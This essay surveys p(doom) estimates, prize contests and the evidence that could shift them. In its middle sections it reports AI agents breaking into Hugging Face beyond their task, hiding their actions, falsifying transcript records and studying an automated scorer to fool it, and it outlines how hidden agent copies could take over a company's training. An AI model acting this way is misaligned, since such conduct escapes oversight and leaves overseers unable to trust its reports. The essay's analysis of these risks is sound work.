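The first figure is so low because, under their assumptions, people already have about 99.5 percent of the welfare that unlimited wealth could bring. Growth of 30 percent therefore makes the future only 0.28 percent better. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum for survival, and that a year of life is worth over 400 times a year's consumption. If a year of life is instead worth six times a year's consumption, which is Jones's figure, the tolerable risk in the same case rises to about 16 percent,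 or to 59 percent with logarithmic utility. The 0.28 percent is thus a poor guide to policy, though 16 percent is still well below many published estimates of p(doom).

### Whether anything changes at 50 percent

Colbourn argues in *P(doom|AGI) is high* that if P(doom|AGI) is 50 percent or more, one can confidently call the race to build AGI a "suicide race", and it becomes a matter of life and death for the people running it. He is right to use the conditional probability, since a developer deciding whether to build AGI should consider what happens if the project succeeds, which at more than 50 percent would probably include the developer's own death.

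No general rule sets 50 percent as the point at which a gamble becomes suicidal. Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers has a 17 percent chance of death, and most people would call that suicidal. With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, Jones's limits on acceptable risk are all about 30 percent or lower, unless the planner gives great weight to the distant future. Someone who expects AI to more than double the value of the future could rationally accept a risk above 50 percent, though this would not entitle them to impose it on everyone else.

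Precautions make sense at probabilities much lower than 50 percent. *Cutting AI safety down to size* puts the threshold for seeking a pause at about a 5 percent chance of extinction or catastrophe. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a 1 percent risk of death. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works.

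Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such calculations can turn into Pascal's wager, in which an enormous stake justifies action however small the probability. The warning applies to arguments that count all the people who might ever live. Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios even if future generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

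Spending to prevent AI doom is justified only if it would reduce the risk, however high p(doom) is. Gilson reports that when Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8 percent of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was negligible or the spending would not have worked. Someone who puts the risk at 50 percent but thinks nothing can reduce it has less reason to fund safety research than someone who puts it at 2 percent and thinks the research could halve it.

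For more drastic measures, the difference between 10 and 50 percent can change the decision. Suppose a treaty would halve the risk of extinction but make the future 10 percent less valuable if humanity survives. Signing is worthwhile if the risk without the treaty is above about 18 percent, so a government that puts the risk at 10 percent should refuse, while one that puts it at 30 or 50 percent should sign.

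## Bounties and prizes for arguments that change the estimate

A foundation that spends hundreds of millions of dollars based on its p(doom) has good reason to pay anyone who can correct that estimate. Two foundations offered such prizes in 2022 and 2023, and several individuals have offered smaller ones, but most of the money was never paid out.

### The Future Fund's $1.5 million prizes

In September 2022 Nick Beckstead of the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published his probabilities for three claims about AI and offered prizes for arguments that changed them. The one closest to a p(doom) was a 15 percent chance that humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential because it loses control of AGI, assuming somebody develops AGI by 2070. This figure leaves out misuse by people. Beckstead found Carlsmith's estimates for the six premises reasonable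 but thought his overall estimate was perhaps somewhat low.

| Beckstead's estimate moves from 15% to | Prize | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | $1.5 million | About 6, against catastrophe |
| 7% | $500,000 | 2.3, against catastrophe |
| 35% | $500,000 | 3, for catastrophe |
| Above 75% | $1.5 million | 17, for catastrophe |

He set the thresholds far apart because large changes are easier to recognize and have clearer consequences for grants. The fund could also pay intermediate amounts for intermediate changes. An entrant who agreed with the 15 percent estimate could still win $200,000 for writing the new standard reference on the question. The fund also promised at least $50,000 to each of the three most informative entries.

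The top prize was harder to win by raising the estimate than by lowering it, because raising it from 15 to 75 percent required a Bayes factor three times as large as lowering it to 3 percent. An argument with a Bayes factor of 5.7 would have earned about $1.5 million if it lowered the estimate, by bringing it to 3 percent. An equally strong argument for raising the estimate would have brought it to 50 percent and earned $500,000, perhaps with something extra.

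A consistent person should also expect to pay the top prize for a higher estimate only rarely. If Beckstead expected the entries to raise his estimate on average, he should have raised it already, so his present 15 percent has to equal the average of the estimates he might hold later. His chance of reaching 75 percent is therefore at most one in five, because a one in five chance of 75 percent contributes 15 points to that average even if every other possible estimate is zero.

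Beckstead admitted that entrants might not trust people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk to recognize that they had been wrong. As a check, the forecasting company Good Judgment was to choose a panel of superforecasters. If the panel thought an entrant deserved one of the large prizes and the fund had refused, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000. This was limited to one entrant per question. The panel could not make the fund change its estimate, but readers would have learned that outsiders were convinced by an argument that had not convinced the fund.

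FTX went bankrupt in November, six weeks before the deadline. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that it now seemed very unlikely that anyone would be paid.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy revived the idea on a smaller scale in March 2023. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 in prizes for six essays. Schukraft and Favaloro hoped that people would publish work they had started for the Future Fund's prize. Entrants could address either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI is developed by 2070.

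This contest had no thresholds. An anonymous panel of staff gave two thirds of the marks for considerations that changed a judge's beliefs and one third for clarifying the concepts involved. The panelists' own estimates of the probability of catastrophe given AGI ranged from about 5 to about 50 percent (Open Philanthropy, 2023). The odds at the top of that range are 19 times those at the bottom, a larger gap than the 17-fold change in odds that would have won the Future Fund's top prize.

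The foundation received 135 entries and announced the winners that September.

| Prize | Essay | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | *AGI and the EMH*, by Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | Lower, because interest rates showed no sign that investors expected transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, by Pope | Lower, because it removes one reason to expect AI's abilities to outrun its values |
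| $37,500 | *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, by Wheaton | Lower, for AI that pretends to share its makers' goals |
| $37,500 | *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Freitas-Groff | Lower for extinction; much less so for loss of control |
| $25,000 | *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Cohen | Lower, but only for AI that imitates people |
| $25,000 | *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Bates | Lower, with a headline figure of 1.6 percent |

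All six winners gave reasons for a lower estimate, although pessimists also entered. *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, a list of entries on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes *Pessimism about AI Safety* and *Without a trajectory change, the development of AGI is likely to go badly*. Colbourn also submitted his case for a 90 percent P(doom|AGI).

The fact that one side won every prize is weak evidence that it has the better arguments. The foundation wanted the best challenges to its own view, and its staff were already worried about AI. The judges sometimes rewarded an essay for clearly stating a conclusion they rejected, and Schukraft could easily imagine another panel choosing different winners.

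Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its report on the 2022 tournament, more than any essay received. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the foundation's views on AI. In December 2022, the foundation had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research, though it had not paid for the tournament itself.

### Whether the funder changed its mind

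When a reader asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's estimates, Schukraft said the entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton". He added that staff held a wide range of opinions, so there was no single estimate to change. In a later Q&A, he repeated that the foundation had no house view on p(doom) and said his team might start surveying senior staff from time to time.

Readers found this frustrating. One pointed out that, despite all the work by entrants and judges, outsiders could not tell which arguments the judges had accepted and which they had only thought well written. The same reader had written a rebuttal of the essay on interest rates and could not see why the judges had rated that essay so highly. Another was upset that the foundation appeared to be growing less worried just as the danger became urgent.

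"Not a ton" could still describe a meaningful change. A judge at 20 percent who accepted evidence that halved the odds of catastrophe would fall to 11 percent. Open Philanthropy published the panel's range before the contest but no comparable range afterwards, so readers can't check how far the judges moved. If the winners were the most persuasive of 135 essays and still changed the judges' estimates little, either the judges already knew most of the arguments or they were hard to persuade.

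David Thorstad, the philosopher who gave Carlsmith's argument a probability of 0.00002 percent, had warned about the second possibility when the contest opened. He thought a panel drawn entirely from one foundation was prone to groupthink. He wrote that a normal scientific prize has at most one or two judges from the funder, with outside experts as the rest, and does not discourage entries of more than 5,000 words. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink and had considered outside judges, but decided against them because the essays were supposed to change the foundation's thinking, which outsiders could not represent. A commenter agreed, because a judge with very different views might pick an argument that nobody at the foundation found convincing.

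Thorstad replied that seeking arguments that Open Philanthropy finds compelling is a different aim from seeking arguments that are compelling. He was right, though the foundation had openly chosen the first aim. The contest is therefore decent evidence of what persuades people who fund AI safety, but poor evidence of what p(doom) should be. The Future Fund's plan for a second panel would have partly served both aims.

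### Colbourn's question

The foundations asked for arguments in either direction, but Greg Colbourn sought them only from people with low estimates. In *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* (Colbourn, April 2023), he asked those who put P(doom|AGI) at 1 to 10 percent what they expected to happen in the other 90 to 99 percent of cases.

Several of those who replied did not have low estimates. One gave 40 percent and another 75 percent. David Johnston multiplied a 99 percent chance that people keep investing sensibly in control, a 65 percent chance that this is enough, and a 70 percent chance that politics also goes well. The product is a 45 percent chance of an acceptable outcome, though he also expected some good outcomes that this calculation leaves out.

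Matthew Barnett put the chance of a sudden takeover that kills everyone in the single digits. He expected AI to improve without great jumps, governments to audit it before it became dangerous, and training to produce systems that were at worst slightly misaligned. People would eventually retire on welfare payments while AI ran the world. Colbourn objected that even subtle misalignment could then destroy nearly everything of value. He later found that Barnett had described almost the same future as the most likely path to doom, except that after people retire, the AIs' values drift until the AIs stop listening to us. So Barnett's low figure depended heavily on counting only sudden takeovers.

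Joshua Blake expected AGI to resemble a very intelligent human more than a relentless maximizer, because humans are the only general intelligence we know. Colbourn called this anthropomorphism, since AI shares none of our evolutionary history. Another commenter suggested that an AGI might refuse to build anything smarter than itself, because it would face its own alignment problem. Colbourn answered that it would also have to stop every less cautious AGI from building one.

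titotal listed eight ways in which humanity might survive, among them that AGI has serious flaws, that conquest is too hard, that early AIs help to defeat later ones, and that a few failed attempts lead to a ban. Colbourn was not persuaded. He answered the first by saying that his question already assumed AGI. He thought it unlikely that narrow AI would prove better than AGI or that computing power would run short, and he could only hope that failed attempts would lead to a ban.

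If the eight ways were independent and each had a 25 percent chance of saving us, the probability of doom would be 10 percent. Without narrow AI and scarce computing power, the two cases in which nobody builds AGI, the probability would be 18 percent, and each of the other six ways would need a 32 percent chance to bring it back to 10. The ways are not independent, so their chances would have to be higher still. titotal's list shows how an estimate of 10 percent could be reasonable but gives little support for one of 1 percent.

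A commenter named Sanjay thought the future was so hard to predict that someone could put the probability of doom below 10 percent without being able to describe what would happen instead. This is a fair answer to Colbourn's question. A doctor can expect a patient to survive the year without knowing how the patient will spend it. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to justify a very low figure. Sanjay also wanted strong action even if the probability was only 1 percent.

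### The $1,000 offer

In *P(doom|AGI) is high*, Colbourn offered up to $1,000 for a detailed technical argument that P(doom|AGI) is 10 percent or less. The argument had to take account of everything in his essay and a companion piece. He suspected low estimates came from ignorance of how hard alignment is, wishful thinking, or a desire to sound respectable. He also offered someone on Twitter $1,000 to finish a promising draft, although the draft had not changed his mind much.

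titotal, who had spent a lot of free time writing technical arguments against high estimates, found the remark about respectability annoying. The argument titotal considered strongest was that conquering the world is extremely hard, especially for an AI that starts with nothing and whose "brain" its opponents can inspect at any time. Colbourn replied that researchers could not yet understand what they saw there, and that human-level hackers, copied and sped up a million times, could destroy civilization without being anywhere near omnipotent. Another commenter pointed out that partial access is still valuable. An army with probes in the enemy general's brain would learn something useful even if neuroscience were far from complete.

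One commenter suggested that AIs that secretly wanted power might still do useful safety research while too weak to seize it. Colbourn asked how anybody could trust their work, and how it could remove every way for criminals to misuse AI. The commenter had claimed only that this was a plausible way to avoid catastrophe, not that it was a safe plan.

Colbourn usually tested an answer by asking whether it closed off every route to disaster. But a P(doom|AGI) of 10 percent allows for failure in one case out of ten, so it doesn't require certainty. Someone who accepts that no known method is reliable can still think that some combination of imperfect methods will probably work. A figure as low as 10 percent does require 90 percent confidence in avoiding disaster, though, and few of the replies gave reasons to be that confident.

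The commenter who had questioned whether each of Colbourn's four problems was enough for doom also accused him of "an isolated demand for rigor", meaning that he held his opponents to a standard of proof that his own side did not meet. The commenter knew of no detailed technical argument for a figure above 10 percent either. Colbourn answered that his essay was only about 1,000 words long, invited a rebuttal of the same length, and said that the bounty was still open.

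The accusation is largely fair. Colbourn's 90 percent relies on the claim that good goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, which is not a detailed technical argument about how training works. He was free to spend his money on whatever he wanted to read, but the lack of a winner is not evidence for 90 percent unless the argument for that figure has met the same standard.

### The burden of proof

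Colbourn thinks common sense now requires AI companies to prove that their products will not cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor instead put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI.

Either rule could be sensible for making decisions when evidence is missing, but neither provides a probability. A drug regulator can refuse to approve an untested drug without believing that it probably kills people, and a court can acquit a defendant who is probably guilty. Colbourn seems to treat a decision rule as a probability estimate when he asks why we shouldn't assume that we are doomed by default. If the companies have failed to prove that AGI is safe, that may be a good reason to stop them from building it, but it doesn't show that P(doom|AGI) is 90 percent rather than 20.

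### Smaller bounties

In late 2022 a LessWrong user whose job involved making AI more capable offered $30 for each link to a respectable person arguing that this kind of work isn't bad, up to $600. The user had come to feel that only foolish people gave AI less than a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and wanted to consider that view fairly. An argument had to seem reasonable to the user but did not have to change the user's mind.

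The user paid for at least seven suggestions, including work by Katja Grace, Ben Garfinkel, the programmer John Carmack and Jan Leike, and turned down many others, including an essay by the physicist David Deutsch. The user posted reasons for the refusals and promised triple payment to anyone who could show that a refusal was unfair. Even so, the user found few people confident that AI is safe through the bounty. Leike has given his p(doom) as 10 to 90 percent.

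In *Bounty available*, a forum user offered AI ethicists $20 to $100 to explain why preventing AI from killing everyone is not a real and important problem. The offer was for ethicists associated with Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who have criticized the focus on extinction, and their explanations did not need to be persuasive. The philosopher Émile Torres responded first and recommended a book. Another reader then pointed out that Torres does consider the problem real and important.

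benwr and Ladish (2024), in *Bounty for Evidence on Some of Palisade Research's Beliefs*, paid for evidence on both sides. Palisade, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, listed 21 of its beliefs and offered at least $20 for the best evidence for each and at least $20 for the best evidence against it. With bonuses, the total came to between $1,040 and $1,840. One entry attacked the belief that people and misaligned AI must eventually fight over resources. It argued that a superintelligence might find it easier to take minerals from asteroids and energy from orbit, and might care just enough about us to leave the Earth alone. The offer has since expired, but its design avoids the charge against Colbourn, because each side had to meet the same standard for the same money.

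Later offers have been less directly about p(doom). *USD500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk*, probably from 2025, was about the risk that a small group might use obedient AI to kill the rest of humanity. The bounty was meant to get people to examine this risk and decide how much weight to give it, though at least one commenter was unsure what it required. Alexander's challenge to Pinker, the best-known attempt at persuasion in 2026, carried no prize. Alexander agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had proposed one because he thought Pinker's writing on AI was dishonorable.

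People sometimes change their estimates a lot without a contest. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* appears to be a sequel to the essay in which Robins arrived at 2.76 percent, and it gives the author's earlier figure as 3.38 percent. The rise to 17.42 percent took just over a year and corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 6, which would have taken Beckstead from 15 percent to just over 50.

### What an unclaimed bounty shows

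Nobody is known to have won Colbourn's $1,000. There may be no good argument for a low estimate, or the people best able to write one may not want to spend weeks on it for $1,000. Colbourn may also fail to recognize a good argument. He campaigns for a ban on AGI, so he would lose much more than the prize money by conceding that an argument had persuaded him.

Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that a good argument exists. If it does, there is perhaps a 10 percent chance that somebody submits it and Colbourn accepts it. If it doesn't, there is perhaps a 1 percent chance that he pays for a bad one. An unclaimed bounty then lowers the probability that a good argument exists only from 50 to 48 percent. For a prize of $1.5 million with an independent jury, the chances might be 60 and 5 percent, and an unclaimed prize would lower the probability from 50 to 30 percent. The Future Fund's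 prize came closer to this than any other offer, but the fund collapsed before anyone could learn from the result.

Proof that nobody can defend a P(doom|AGI) of 10 percent or less would still leave every figure above 10 percent open. To support a figure of 50 percent or more, a sponsor would have to offer a bounty for the best argument that the probability is below 50 percent, which is much easier to argue than 10 percent or less.

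## What evidence would move an estimate to 50 percent

The prize essays did not change their judges' estimates much. Events might have more effect, and how strong the evidence must be to reach 50 percent depends on a person's starting estimate.

| Starting estimate | Who gives it | Bayes factor needed to reach 50% | Observations needed if each has a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Samotsvety, for takeover by 2100 | 3 | 1.6 |
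| 16% | AI researchers in 2023 (mean) | 5 | 2.4 |
| 10% | Hubinger's lower limit for extinction within a decade | 9 | 3.2 |
| 5% | AI researchers in 2023 (median) | 19 | 4.2 |
| 1% | Superforecasters, for extinction if AGI exists by 2070 | 99 | 6.6 |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters, for extinction by 2100 | About 260 | 8.0 |

The last column assumes that the observations are independent. Three of them together raise an estimate from 10 percent to 47 percent, just short of 50.

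Events that most people expected cannot raise the odds of catastrophe much. The probability of an observation if a catastrophe is coming is at most 1, so its Bayes factor cannot exceed 1 divided by its probability if no catastrophe is coming. Something that had an even chance of happening anyway can at most double the odds. Going from 10 to 50 percent multiplies the odds by nine, so a single observation could justify it only if it had at most an 11 percent chance of happening with no catastrophe coming.

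### How often a large increase should happen

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith describes people who try a new AI model, find it impressive and become much more worried about catastrophe. This makes sense if the model surprised them. If they already expected AI to improve that much, they should have been just as worried before they saw it.

He relies on the rule that a person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, which also limited how often Beckstead could expect to pay his top prize. So nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their estimate will ever grow *x*-fold. Someone at 10 percent who responds correctly to evidence has at most a 20 percent chance of ever reaching 50 percent. For someone at 5 percent the limit is 10 percent, and for someone at the superforecasters' 0.38 percent it is less than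 1 percent. Thorstad, at 0.00002 percent, has at most a 0.01 percent chance of ever seeing evidence that takes him above 0.2 percent. The rule also applies to pessimists, so a person at 99.99 percent should see at most a 1 percent chance of ever falling to 99 percent.

You can follow this rule and still predict which way your estimate will probably move, though people often misread the rule as forbidding that. Carlsmith gives an example that he credits to Katja Grace. You are in a boat and 80 percent sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8 percent. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10 percent, even though you still expect to survive.

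Some estimates of AI risk are low partly because AGI may not arrive. Someone who gives AGI a 70 percent chance of arriving by 2070, and a 10 percent chance of causing doom if it does, puts the overall risk at 7 percent. That figure should rise toward 10 percent as AGI's arrival becomes more certain. To reach 50 percent, they would need evidence that AGI is more dangerous than they thought, not just that it is coming.

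Carlsmith thinks many people get this wrong because distant events don't feel real to them. He imagines someone who is 80 percent sure that GPT-6, which was then years away, will be "scary smart". This person gives doom a 20 percent chance if it is and 10 percent if it isn't, for a total of 18 percent. When the model arrives and is scary smart, they find their estimate is really 50 percent. If they had foreseen this, they would have said 42 percent from the beginning.

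Carlsmith decided he had made a similar mistake. In 2021 he gave a 5 percent chance of doom by 2070 and a 65 percent chance that somebody would build the relevant systems. Together, these estimates implied that if the systems were built, he would be about 92 percent confident of survival. He realized he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of doom.

Fear felt close to a danger is not always a good guide to its probability. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that they will think a crash more likely once they board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith trusts his future self more on AI because he will have seen far more evidence by then. He also warns against keeping a new estimate low because an old one made a higher figure look unlikely, since the old estimate may have been wrong.

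### Events that forecasters said would change their minds

To find the most informative events, McCaslin and colleagues built conditional trees, diagrams that show how an estimate would change if one event happened, and then another. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which developments would most change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight skeptical superforecasters and eleven concerned experts then judged some of these questions. The superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.25 percent, and the experts' was 17 percent.

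The table gives each group's average probability for some of these events, and the average number by which its members would multiply their probability of extinction if each one happened.

| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: multiplier | Experts: chance | Experts: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, traveling, going online or using their money | 16% | 13 | 37% | 1.9 |
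| By 2030, after a costly incident, developers or experts conclude that a leading company's AI behaved deceptively | 32% | 3.2 | 66% | 1.1 |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |
| By 2050, AI causes over a million deaths that no human intended, and experts see no effective response | 6% | 23 | Not asked | Not asked |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, experts agree that alignment is very difficult, and politicians pay it too little attention | 38% | 1.3 | 19% | 4.2 |
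| By 2070, no AGI exists that does well on tests of alignment | 34% | 0.8 | 46% | 1.5 |

A million deaths followed by a failed response would raise the superforecasters' average from 0.25 percent to only about 6 percent. Seven of them also estimated the risk if four bad events all happened: the first, third and fourth in the table, and a finding by experts that cheap pathogens able to cause extinction would soon be feasible. By then their average had risen to 0.94 percent, mainly because one of them had gone from 1 to 4.2 percent. The four events together would multiply that average by about 11, to 10 percent. If none of the events happened, it would fall by about 70 percent.

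Averages from so few people can mislead. The superforecasters' multiplier of 13 for the first event comes almost entirely from one person, who gave the event a 0.5 percent chance but would raise their estimate of doom 100-fold if it happened. The others would hardly change their estimates on average. The experts' multiplier of 4.2 would raise an estimate of 17 percent to about 71 percent, but only five experts answered that question. Many superforecasters also struggled with conditional forecasts and at first gave answers that broke the rules of probability.

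Both groups cared about actual harm from AI, but the experts cared more about alignment. The most informative question for the experts was whether any AGI would do well on tests of alignment by 2070. Superforecasters would become slightly less worried if none did, perhaps because they took this to mean that nobody had built AGI at all. A discovery about AI's goals could therefore alarm an expert but not a superforecaster, who might become more worried only after AI had harmed someone.

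### The Hugging Face intrusion

The second event in the table has arguably happened. In July 2026, the OpenAI agents that had set up a secret message board during a cybersecurity test also broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to cheat. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days investigating. According to Basu's *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 agents joined the attack.

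Many of the agents recognized that breaking into a real company had nothing to do with their assignment, and most of those continued. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn something. The agents put a lot of effort into hiding what they had done, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false records of the agents' actions. The investigators found a handful of agents that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that alerted it.

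Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected something much smaller. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) compares the incident with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, when single agents edited a test or opened a file of answers. By that measure, she thinks the incident is more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. If the company then handed more of its work to AI, that group could gain control of how the company trains later models. She also doubts there will be another warning this clear, because future agents may hide from people as carefully as these hid from an automated scorer.

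Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, thinks people are underselling the case for optimism. He compares the incident to a crash test of a car without seat belts, airbags or automatic brakes, where you would expect the dummies to do badly. A commenter on Cotra's essay suggested a simpler explanation than rogue intentions: the agents were trying very hard to finish a task, and communicating and hiding information helped. Some agents also showed restraint. One refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", and another stopped a plan to email a real person.

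The crash-test comparison holds only if the missing safeguards are reliable when companies use them and a stronger AI could not remove them. But the commenter's explanation fits the agents' messages well, and it reduces how much the incident should change an estimate. Developers who reward persistence and set impossible tasks would probably see something like this whether or not AI is going to cause a catastrophe. Still, cooperation and concealment on this scale were more likely if training often produces dangerous goals. A Bayes factor of about 2 seems fair, which would raise an estimate of 10 percent to about 18 percent, and one of 5 percent to about 9.5 percent.

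METR has also recorded dozens of other incidents involving all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It would be a mistake to double the odds of doom for each one, because the companies use similar training methods and one cause could explain most of the incidents. Five doublings would raise even a 3 percent estimate to about 50 percent.

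### Tests that models recognize

Developers also test models for misbehavior, but a model may behave well only because it recognizes the test. Cotra reports that the agents in the intrusion had already found a way to get the answer to any task, but expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and check how they had got it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn more about the scorer so that they could fool it.

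A clever system will notice when a situation looks artificial, so recognizing a test is not in itself a sign of bad intentions, but it does make good results weaker evidence of good intentions. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a model is scheming. If the tests expose half of all schemers, a clean result lowers that estimate to 14 percent. If most schemers would recognize the tests and behave well, so that only a tenth were exposed, the same result would lower it only to 23 percent.

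### Faster progress

METR also tracks what AI can do. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly software tasks, and works out how long a task can be before an AI fails at it half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour, and it has grown rapidly since.

Worried readers take METR's results to mean that there is less time to solve alignment, while others point out that METR measured ability, not goals. Both are right, and the waterfall shows how to combine the two points. Someone who sees a 70 percent chance of AGI by 2040, and a 25 percent chance of takeover if it comes, has an unconditional estimate of 17.5 percent. If METR's results made them certain that AGI would come by then, their estimate would rise to 25 percent. It would rise further only if they also thought that such rapid progress made AGI more dangerous.

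Faster progress on long tasks probably does make AGI somewhat more dangerous, because researchers and governments would have less time to learn from weaker systems. It is also indirectly linked to AI's goals, since the persistence that helps an AI finish long projects also made OpenAI's agents look for ways around an impossible task. But developers had expected AI to manage longer tasks, so anyone who shared that expectation should already have included most of this risk in their estimate.

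### Progress on alignment and oversight

Most of the encouraging evidence comes from efforts to align today's models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that progress in aligning models with what people want has eased concern, although some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

Worried readers reply, as *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* sets out, that a model may be nice and able to discuss moral philosophy, but much more training on long tasks could still produce an AI that pursues the wrong goals. Developers also cannot measure a goal that an AI never reveals. The progress is therefore good evidence that people can fix the failures they can see, but weak evidence about the failures that would matter most in a superintelligence.

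Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, hope to read an AI's goals directly, which would help reveal hidden ones. Nobody can yet do this reliably. Even a partial tool could be useful, because detecting a lie doesn't require explaining everything the network does.

Governments and companies have also begun to respond. Basu reports that after the intrusion, OpenAI slowed development of new frontier models and more than 100 companies signed a letter about AI-powered cyberattacks. In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help pace progress. According to *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, the Trump administration temporarily restricted access to two Anthropic models in June, fearing that foreign adversaries would use them in devastating cyberattacks. The White House has also issued new cybersecurity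 frameworks for leading AI models but has not published the details.

These steps are evidence against the view that society will ignore warnings until it is too late. But an open letter doesn't bind a company. Much will depend on whether outsiders can see what happens inside the companies. After the intrusion, METR asked companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the motives behind the worst ones and how training had produced those motives. An investigator with that kind of access could produce much stronger evidence, in either direction, than one who sees only what a company chooses to publish.

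For P(doom|AGI), rough factors might be 2 for the intrusion, 0.8 for the progress on alignment and 0.9 for the political response. Their product is about 1.4, which would raise an estimate of 5 percent to 7, 10 percent to 14, and 25 percent to 32. Other people will choose different factors, but moving from 10 to 50 percent would require a product more than six times as large.

### Whether today's models are evidence about superintelligence

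All of this could be irrelevant if superintelligence will be completely unlike today's AI. Scribner notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* admits that its author trusts current models mostly because they could not seize power even if they tried. Their good behavior may therefore be weak evidence of how a system able to seize power would behave.

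Some people dismiss evidence from current models only when it is encouraging. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried researcher in 2018 who would accept experimental evidence as a reason for more concern but only theoretical arguments as a reason for less. That cannot be right, because if current models are no evidence about superintelligence, the Hugging Face intrusion and every encouraging experiment all have a Bayes factor of 1. An estimate then depends entirely on theory, and a theory that makes no testable prediction about earlier systems can never be shown to be wrong. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* makes this last point, as do critics of Yudkowsky and Soares.

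Failures of alignment methods on current models can still be stronger evidence than successes. Suppose there is an even chance that today's methods would work on a superintelligence. Suppose also that they have a 90 percent chance of working on current models if they would work on a superintelligence, and a 70 percent chance if they wouldn't, because current models are easier to align. Seeing the methods fail now would raise the probability that they would fail on a superintelligence from 50 to 75 percent, while seeing them succeed would lower it only to about 44 percent.

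The difference between weak and strong systems is a reason to use factors close to 1 and to give more weight to evidence from stronger models as they arrive, but not to ignore the evidence from weak ones. Carlsmith accepts that some dangers might give no warning until shortly before a disaster. People who expect this should say so in advance and not count any warnings that do appear as support for their view.

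### People who changed their estimates

The largest recent fall came from David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the probability of extinction by AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, and the new estimate applies even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. This change requires a Bayes factor of 8 to 19 against extinction, depending on which ends of the ranges one compares. Transformer connects such changes with recent progress on alignment, and reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his AI safety job the month before because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work.

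The same month, Yoshua Bengio said that his own new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes its author's estimate falling more slowly, over about five years, mainly because language models turned out to lack some of the properties the author had feared. The author still thinks researchers have done only 10 to 20 percent of the work and are not on course to finish in time.

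All three changes at the start of 2026 came before the intrusion, which pushed some people the other way. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone at an AI safety organization who had put their p(doom) at 5 to 15 percent, "in a kind of emotional vibes way". They had found it silly to imagine an AI trying to escape during a test, and had expected politicians to step in once the danger became real. After the intrusion, they came to see a serious loss of control as the default outcome, and worried that laws might take years when only months were left. They gave no new figure, and still thought it more likely than not that society would change course.

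This person should ask how surprising the intrusion was, according to the rule about future estimates. They read Yudkowsky's arguments in 2022 and found them convincing, but the danger had not felt real. Carlsmith describes this same pattern, so part of the change in their estimate probably corrects an earlier mistake.

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* lets readers separate the effect of new evidence from that of the author's reconsideration. The author's all-things-considered estimate rose by a factor of about 6 in a year, while the estimate based on the arguments alone rose only from 37.5 to 42.2 percent. AI agents that broke rules they understood made the author doubt more strongly that intelligence brings moral goodness, but a series of incidents that alarmed people without causing a catastrophe made the author more hopeful that humans would notice a dangerous AI in time to stop it.

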